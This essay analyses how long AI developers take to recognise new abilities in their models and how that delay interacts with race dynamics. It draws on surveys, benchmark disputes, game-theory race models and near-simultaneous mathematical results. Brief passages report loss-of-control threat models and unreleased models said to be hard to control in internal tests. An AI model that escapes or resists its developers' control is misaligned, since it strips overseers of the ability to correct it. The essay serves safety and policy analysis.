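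Something similar may have happened with FrontierMath. Models passed Todd's August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. Models available at the time of the forecast might already have achieved some of that performance with better scaffolds or larger token budgets. Retesting them with current methods would show how much of his error came from underestimating what they could already do.

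Low expectations can also delay recognition by changing how people interpret ambiguous evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has an ability after a new observation are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is if the model has the ability than if it doesn't. Suppose a colleague reports an impressive result that is five times as likely if the model has the ability. Someone who previously gave the ability a 50% chance should now give it 83%, but someone who started at 5% should give it only 21%. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the first is likely to run a thorough test, so the second person's low estimate may go uncorrected.

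### What Anthropic's staff thought of a new model

Staff who use a model every day have evidence that outside forecasters lack. Anthropic surveyed 18 people internally about the strengths and limitations of Claude Mythos Preview. It did not disclose their roles or how it chose them. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of work on its scaffold. For the previous model, the equivalent numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with these numbers, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

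Even if the 18 respondents were a random sample of staff, one positive answer would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff holding that view. The survey is more useful for the weaknesses respondents identified. They thought the model was worse than a junior colleague at managing a vague, week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its work and judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

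Mythos Preview looked more capable in the automated tests. It passed every threshold that Anthropic equates with four or eight hours of human work, and two of the three set at 40 hours. Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests used well-defined tasks that a program could score, whereas staff also gave the model vague ones.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how a model can perform well on tests and still make factual errors in everyday work. An employee asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial and found four factual errors, despite asking it twice to check its facts. The model could work out the right answers when challenged, but it hadn't checked its claims before writing them. The same model might do better work with a scaffold that made it check every claim, and the four respondents who were optimistic about three months of scaffolding may have had such improvements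 in mind.

Anthropic judged that the model could not replace its researchers, but acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to others. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether staff recognised everything the model could do.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A job at Anthropic is a fairly concrete standard, but people have much more trouble agreeing on whether a model has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means intelligence equal to a human's in all areas. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the first AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

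*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", so he was not announcing that the model had met a fixed standard. The term had once triggered provisions in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but no longer did.

Brockman had cited ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test, but ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thought there was not enough evidence to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does report that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the test's levels. TNW objects that Astra's near-perfect score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and that the standard setup gave a score 37 points lower.

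Other critics thought no such score could settle the matter. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh pointed out that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only part of human intelligence. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, thought the definition of AGI was too unstable for anyone to judge the claim. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive. He expected it to do best in fields where a program can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended work.

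People also disagreed about unimpressive scores. Astra scored 61 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. TNW took this as a sign that Astra's gains were real but narrow. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) describes users and journalists in the United States and elsewhere who concluded that the index didn't reflect the model's progress. The overall score can stay flat while the underlying results change a lot. Astra made far fewer false statements on the firm's knowledge test and did better at long projects, but did worse on several other tests.

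OpenAI also had a financial interest in Brockman's claim, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to scrutinise the claim, but it doesn't show he was wrong.

### Can a definition settle it?

According to Information Age, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. An autonomous model that outperformed people at most paid work, but needed far more practice than a person to learn each job, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

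*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult, whom an AI must at least equal in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

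| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is useful for detection because it shows that GPT-5 improved most at reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and not at all at forming lasting memories. The total score is harder to interpret. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system with no marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90, although it could not retain anything new between sessions.

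The total score also depends on how the abilities are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. This suggests that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero.

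It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. Reynolds regards external storage as a way of faking memory, but a developer who wants to know what a model can do under any feasible use should count a scaffold that lets the model save and retrieve notes.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would make the approach of general AI obvious to everyone at once. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who were alone, but by only 38% of groups of three. People in a group saw the others looking calm, and nobody wanted to seem foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people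 can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expected no equivalent signal for AI. He thought researchers would keep disagreeing about what each new result meant until very late. Even those closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they achieved it two years later.

Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people in groups can indeed be slow to respond to danger, but she doubted that they need a single event before they can act without embarrassment. Real fire alarms also help in other ways, such as by providing evidence of a fire. Evidence about AI can build up gradually, and people can persuade one another to take it seriously without waiting for an alarm.

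The reaction to Astra supports Yudkowsky's prediction that people would disagree, since even the president of a leading developer could not persuade experts that AGI had arrived. It also fits Grace's view that people can act before they agree. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that AI executives were jointly calling for a slowdown during the dispute.

Gradual progress makes disagreement likely even when everyone sees the same results. Suppose that people call a model generally intelligent when it passes a certain level on some scale, and that the most demanding person's level is Δ points above the least demanding person's. If the best models improve by r points a year, and the most demanding person raises the standard by s points a year, the time between the first person being convinced and the last is

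T = Δ / (r − s)

If the difference is 30 points and models improve by 14 points a year, agreement takes about two years with a fixed standard and more than four with a standard that rises by seven points a year. Agreement never happens if the standard rises as fast as the models improve.

People have good reason to raise their standards when a model passes a test by a shortcut, because this shows that the test was a poor measure of the ability they cared about. But Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as specialised systems master tasks that people once thought required human intelligence.

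Even a numerical comparison with people can be disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) thought they were close. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new models with human forecasts from 2024, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. Having people and models answer the same new questions would resolve much of this disagreement.

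Before it trains a model, a developer can write down which results would count as a particular general ability, so that its later judgements depend less on changing standards. It could also ask staff to predict those results. It would then know whether the model had surprised them or whether they had changed their minds about what counted.

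## Formal models of races in which developers are unsure of their own abilities

A developer that recognises a new ability early can take precautions sooner. But it also learns its chances of beating its rivals, which may tempt it to hurry. Researchers use formal models to work out which effect is larger. In these models, a few simplified competitors choose between speed and safety, each allowing for what the others will do.

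### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

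A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability matters more when m is large, because the gaps between teams are then usually too wide to close by skimping on safety.

A team may know every team's capability, only its own, or none at all, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the last case was close to the real situation in 2013, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. A company with an unrecognised ability in its current system is in a similar position, because it doesn't know how much progress it has already made.

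### Why knowledge can raise the risk

For each case, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anything about capabilities. They choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is ε × es/m. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, or ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

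s = m/(2e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With m = 0.5 and e = 0.5, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know everything, the outcome depends on the gap d between their capabilities. To overtake a leader that chooses s, the weaker team must reduce its precautions to just below s − d. Winning this way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The weaker team therefore gives up only if s is no more than d/e, so the leader chooses s = d/e, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap between two random capabilities is m/3, so the winner's average precautions are m/(3e) when m is no larger than e. In the same example, that average is one third, and the risk rises to about 67%.

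The risk is even higher, at 78%, when each team knows only its own capability. More capable teams then use part of their advantage to take extra precautions, which brings all the scores closer together. Cutting precautions by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by six percentage points, compared with two when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example and three others.

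| Teams | m | e | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Accurate knowledge of the teams' abilities can therefore make a race more dangerous. It makes less difference with five teams, because competition already makes the race very dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even when they expect success to leave them worse off.

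These percentages are averages, and full knowledge sometimes makes a race safer. In the two-team example, the gap is larger than 0.25 a quarter of the time, and the leader then takes more precautions than an ignorant team would. If the gap is 0.05, the leader's precautions fall to 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when unsafe development gave them a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices well. The result comes from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so it is weak evidence about how a company would behave.

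### Precautions against an ability nobody has noticed

In the race model, precautions work equally well whether or not a team knows what it has built. In practice, a company that thinks it has an ordinary chatbot might concentrate on preventing offensive replies and leave the system connected to the internet. If the system can also break into other computers, most of that effort does nothing to prevent it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says that one way people could lose control of an AI is if its operators underestimate it and rely on safeguards designed for weaker systems. Anthropic came close to this in its early use of Claude Mythos Preview, because its 24-hour review missed the behaviour that later worried the company most.

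Suppose the model is changed so that precautions against an unrecognised ability are only a fraction q as effective as they would otherwise be, and a project succeeds with probability q × s. If this applies equally to both teams, every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so each team's best choice of s stays the same. In the main example, the teams still choose s = 0.5, even if they know that their precautions may not work well.

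| Effectiveness of precautions without knowledge (q) | Risk of disaster without knowledge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 88% |

Ignorance is therefore more dangerous than full knowledge once precautions lose more than a third of their effectiveness. This threshold is the same whenever m is no larger than e. In this example, ignorant teams remain safer than teams that know only their own capability until q falls below about 0.44.

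The true value of q is unknown and probably varies between precautions. Keeping a system off the internet, or limiting who can use it, protects against many abilities that nobody has thought of, whereas a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons does nothing to stop a cyberattack. The argument for ignorance is strongest if developers rely on broad restrictions, but these also make a product less useful, so a company that sees no particular danger has little reason to adopt them.

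Precautions could also fail completely beyond a certain point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple model by Carlsmith in which an AI is safe only if its capability is below the level its developer can handle safely. Suppose a developer can safely handle a level of 100 and believes its system is at 95, but better elicitation would show that it is at 110. The developer would see no reason to stop, although its system has already passed the limit.

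### When it helps to know about rivals

In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. If their scores are a₁ and a₂, the first state wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a₁ − a₂)))

where k is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time when k = 1, 62% when k = 5 and 88% when k = 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

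Formal analysis confirms that states which know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states which know only their own. Making everyone's capability public has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up, while those that discover they are close cut precautions to try to win.

Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when k was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps in new fields and early stages of research, but can cause a race to the bottom near the end. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that a confident frontrunner may be more willing to race to superintelligence if it knows exactly what capability it needs.

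Two Cold War examples illustrate the effects of private and public knowledge:

- In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles and kept the true number secret. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.
- When the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States discovered that it was close behind in a race to which it had given little priority. It launched its own satellite four months later.

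Better information might have prevented the missile build-up, but in the space race it led a state to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it. The cases also concern what states knew about each other, and none involves a government that had working missiles or satellites without realising it.

In the basic model, only the winner of a race can cause a disaster, but several AI companies release systems, so the loser can cause one too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include this, competitors take fewer precautions, because each one's care protects against only part of the total risk. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to safety, e is 0.5 and competitors know no one's capabilities, including their own, the formula gives precautions a quarter lower than in the basic model, unless they were already at the maximum.

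### What a safety warning tells a rival

A laboratory that recognises a dangerous ability can warn the people who need to defend against it, but the warning also suggests to rivals that the laboratory has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger and a rival that may speed up its research in response. Laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up.

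In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is ahead. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. Each warning has a 61% chance of making the rival speed up, yet the warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. A larger reward raises the reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then always speeds up, and the risk rises by 0.077 percentage points.

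In this example, with the moderate reward, allowing laboratories to report confidentially makes the overall reduction in risk more than six times as large. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose the confidential channel, and the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls to 8%. If there is no outside reward and laboratories warn only to prevent a shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory that shares the danger wouldn't publish a warning that did more harm than good.

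The results depend on the numbers Ding chose, but they show that the danger from sharing information partly depends on who receives it. A company must recognise an ability before it can arrange protection, but it can do both without announcing its progress to everyone.

### The lead and the detection delay

None of these race models includes the detection delay, which can use up some or all of a developer's lead. The rival may be slow to recognise the ability too. As an illustration, suppose that one developer's system gains an ability at the start of the year and its nearest rival's system gains it six months later. The table shows how much of the six-month lead is left for caution once the first developer recognises the ability:

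| First developer's delay | Rival's delay | First developer finds out | Rival finds out | Time left for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | Month 2 | Month 8 | 4 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | Month 8 | Month 14 | None |
| 8 months | 1 month | Month 8 | Month 7 | None |

When both delays are eight months, the first developer still finds out six months before its rival. This lead doesn't make up for the lost time, because the rival's customers or attackers might already be using the ability. If the first developer's delay is eight months and the rival's is one month, the rival finds out first, although its system gained the ability second. A developer can therefore gain a competitive advantage by testing better, without building a better system.

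An announcement can also shorten the rival's delay. If the first developer recognises the ability in month 2 and announces how it did so, the rival can test for it as soon as its own system is ready in month 6, instead of discovering it in month 8. The four months available for caution remain, but competition is more intense afterwards.

Two developers can be in a close race without knowing it if neither has noticed what its own system can do. Suppose the two systems gain an ability one month apart and neither company notices for eight months. When the first company discovers the ability in its own system, it sees no sign that its rival has it and may assume that it has plenty of time. But the rival's system has had the ability for seven months, and the rival may need only a few days to find it with the same prompts or scaffold. Such close races are realistic, given that the best public systems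 from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on Epoch AI's index within days of each other in November 2026.

Detection delays eventually end, which is a serious problem for the conclusion that ignorance is safer. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that stay ignorant with teams that know everything from the start. Two companies that discover they are almost level move suddenly from the first case to the most dangerous version of the second, in which a small gap leads to few precautions. Ignorance has then postponed the dangerous stage, and neither company has used the extra months to prepare for the ability. The delay would help only if the companies' safety work during that time also protected against abilities they didn't know they had.

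### Slowing down when progress is hidden

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies supported slowing development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, the risk of disaster rises as the more advanced firm moves further beyond a safety threshold, which advances at a fixed speed g. Firms can move at speeds up to 1, so each is tempted to exceed g to gain market share.

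Firms may keep each other in check by threatening to race if the other one does. This works less well if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay of L. By then, a firm that broke the agreement immediately has built up a lead of

(1 − g) × L

For example, if safety advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race even if the delay is short. When it is high enough, they can hold back however long the delay is. At intermediate levels, they can hold back only if the delay is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay by reporting on systems before release.

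Each firm in this model always knows its own capability. A real firm can't report an ability it hasn't recognised, so its detection delay adds to the time before a rival finds out. If a firm takes four months to recognise an ability and another two to disclose it, its rival waits six months, even though the firm has been honest. The firm could also break an agreement without knowing it. Outside evaluators would shorten the delay only for abilities they know how to test.

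Faster monitoring can also discourage firms from stopping early. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop development permanently but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster occurs, because a firm that stops alone loses ground for too long before its rival notices and follows. If the delay is somewhat shorter, each firm may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent them from stopping early, while a larger one would make early stopping possible again.

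## Developers working in parallel: how close they are and how they react

In the previous section's race models, one developer's lead over another is an assumption. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI produced several similar results within hours, days or months of each other, so we can estimate some real leads. The estimates are rough because companies choose when to announce an ability and rarely disclose when a model first had it.

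### Similar results close together

On Epoch AI's combined measure of exploit writing, the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If OpenAI's next models also stayed three months ahead of the trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level about four months after Anthropic did, though the intervals are wide enough to allow no lead or a lead of about a year. Mythos Preview nevertheless seemed to lose its lead in cybersecurity quickly. Within about two months of its announcement on 7 April, sceptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of tests.

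Other large companies were further behind. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a complete attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs and Meta's Muse Spark in none.

Mathematical results have more precise dates. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding methods whose exponent grows more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic released its paper later. But Anthropic's paper,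 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates the discovery of its core algorithm to 16 October. An internal Claude model found the algorithm without human input, using 14 million output tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens, the smaller budget in AISI's cyber experiments, would have ended before the model found it.

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, and OpenAI released its own later that day (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table. Their definitions are almost identical, but the determinant is easy to compute, while the work needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The releases were 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).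 By then, Google was producing such proofs too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196*.

The companies' best public models have also been close in overall ability. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's record on Epoch AI's index within eight days of Fable's release. Before that, Anthropic took 67 days to overtake GPT-6 Astra with a public model.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually trail the leading models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them were about three months behind on average. At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the best publicly available models. They must be further behind the leading companies' internal models, but outsiders can't measure that gap.

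### What the dates can explain

The simplest explanation for these near ties is that both companies use similar methods at a similar scale. They train similar kinds of model with very large amounts of computing power, and use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. If these inputs largely determine what a model can do, both companies' models should gain the same abilities at about the same time. However, staff who change employer can take methods with them, and one company can learn what to try from another's announcement.

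Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced its refutation, so news of the refutation cannot have led to the discovery. But shortly before the discovery, on the night of 6 October, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Open No More*). Several were famous questions in the same branch of computer science. Anthropic could have reacted by giving its own model similar problems, although no public evidence shows that it did.

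For VP ≠ VNP, the dates almost rule out copying. OpenAI's release included about 440,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. To write these after seeing Anthropic's paper, OpenAI would have had to produce nearly 2,000 lines a minute. The proofs also share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about

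exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a weaker result. A company that had copied its rival's proof would have had little reason to weaken it.

The timing of the two releases was probably not a coincidence, though. If each company had independently chosen a random release time within the same 60 days, the chance of the releases being so close would have been about 0.5%. Even with 20 shared results, the chance of at least one such near tie would be only about 10%. OpenAI may well have had its proof ready and published it in response to Anthropic's. Anthropic could likewise have been responding to OpenAI on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because it had held its algorithm for ten days when OpenAI made its announcement.

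The near tie on Epoch AI's index has a similar explanation. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-6.2 Astra in response to a model released a few days earlier, and could at most have changed Astra's release date.

In another case, a rival's news did lead a developer to discover an ability in its own model. OpenAI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's staff then gave the problem to Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they ran isolated copies of the model, had one copy summarise the ideas, and passed the summary to further copies that worked independently. Mythos solved the problem, often by a different route from OpenAI's model. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, called this a sign of "serious overhang".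 Anthropic learned that Mythos could do this only after OpenAI's result had shown that the problem was worth trying.

The announcement also gave Anthropic a hint by revealing that the conjecture was false. Even without a hint about the method, a company that knows a rival has succeeded is more likely to pay for a long search or a second attempt. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which a second attempt helped. An unreleased Claude model had tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis without success. After an employee who was not a mathematician told it to try again, the model coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new result related to the hypothesis, though not a proof of it.

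Information can also reach a rival through its customers. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, spent a year working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to a comment in the forum thread *anaguma's Shortform*, OpenAI researchers later told Buckmaster that an internal model had produced a proof on the same subject. Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. His suspicion isn't evidence that OpenAI did so, but it shows why two companies' results may not be independent even when neither has published anything.

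The role of staff moves is harder to judge. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic, so the companies have shared some methods from the start. Later moves could explain why both use similar training methods, but not why their results arrive within days of each other, unless someone passed on news of a particular result. Both companies found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 but have kept the dates secret, so those dates can't help separate these explanations.

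Shared methods best explain why both companies' models had the abilities. News from a rival can lead a company to look for an ability or publish a result sooner, so publication dates tend to make leads look shorter than they were.

### Leads compared with detection delays

| Result | First date | Rival's date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits at the level of Mythos Preview | 7 April (announcement) | Early August (estimate from the trend) | About 4 months |
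| Highest score on Epoch AI's index (169) | 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 November (Claude Fable 5.2) | 67 days |
| Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 16 October (Claude's algorithm) | 25 October (date on OpenAI's manuscript) | 9 days |
| Highest score on Epoch AI's index (174) | 9 November (Claude Fable 5.2) | By 17 November (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Up to 8 days |
| Proving VP ≠ VNP | 23 November (Anthropic's release) | 23 November (OpenAI's release) | Under 4 hours |

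The nine-day gap could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's model may have found its method well before the date on the manuscript, so OpenAI could have been first. A single proof also depends on luck and on which problems people choose. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it before the October release. Two equally capable models could easily solve the same problem weeks apart, and a weaker model could solve it first. The gaps on the index and in writing exploits are better evidence about broad ability because they draw on many tests.

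These gaps are short compared with some of the detection delays described earlier. The delay was two to 20 months for GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, depending on what counts as recognition, and up to four months for Mythos Preview's attack on the signature method HAWK. For its exploits, the delay was probably only a few weeks.

If a developer has a four-month lead and takes two weeks to recognise a new ability, it has about three and a half months left for precautions. If it takes four months, it has no time left. If the true lead is only about a week, even a two-week delay is too long. The few recorded delays are not a random sample, so nobody can calculate how often a lead runs out before the developer recognises the ability. But leads and delays appear to be similar in length, so a developer can't assume it will recognise an ability while it is still ahead.

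A developer also can't rely on outsiders to know who is ahead. On 21 October, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) suggested in *Reading Messy Proofs* that Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model. They could not have known that an internal Claude model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis five days earlier.

### Restricting, releasing or keeping a model inside

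Once a company recognises a powerful ability, it can limit access to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Restrictions on a public model cause more resentment. Fortune (2026) reports an outcry in June over limits on what Claude Fable 5 would do for AI researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access to leading models in an underhand way "appalling". Some safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic objected too. Such limits can keep a dangerous ability away from attackers, but they may also stop independent researchers from discovering what a model can do.

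Competition can push a company to publish sooner. The VP ≠ VNP releases are probably an example, although publishing a proof is much less risky than releasing the model that found it. By late October, OpenAI had become more careful even with proofs. It asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers who could study its new results, and followed their advice on how to release each one. Live Science reports that it also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Companies whose public models are nearly tied may therefore be further apart in the models they have built.

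Some employees want their companies to keep the strongest models for internal use only. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' researchers. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

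An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees still feared that executives would put profits first. The sources are anonymous and may be more worried than most of their colleagues, but their account of stronger internal models fits the mathematical results, many of which came from unreleased systems.

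Restricting a model to internal use protects the public from direct misuse, but it also reduces the number of people who might notice an unexpected ability. If one user in 10,000 would come across a particular ability in a given month, the chance that at least one of 3,000 employees would find it is about 26%, while a million users would almost certainly find it. Employees use models more intensively than most customers do, which narrows the difference, but their interests are less varied. A rival might then discover the ability first by releasing a similar model and watching what its users do with it.

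### Calls for a slowdown and the antitrust suit

Several executives have argued that the whole industry should slow down. In September, Amodei published an essay on pacing the development of the most advanced AI, and Anthropic's head of alignment research endorsed its warning that progress was becoming too fast to keep safe. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei later wrote a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

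The small gaps between developers help explain why executives ask for joint limits. A company with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, but one with a one-week lead would fall behind almost immediately, and its pause would do little to delay the technology. A short lead also makes it tempting to call for limits while continuing to race, so a company's own delays are better evidence of its intentions than its public statements.

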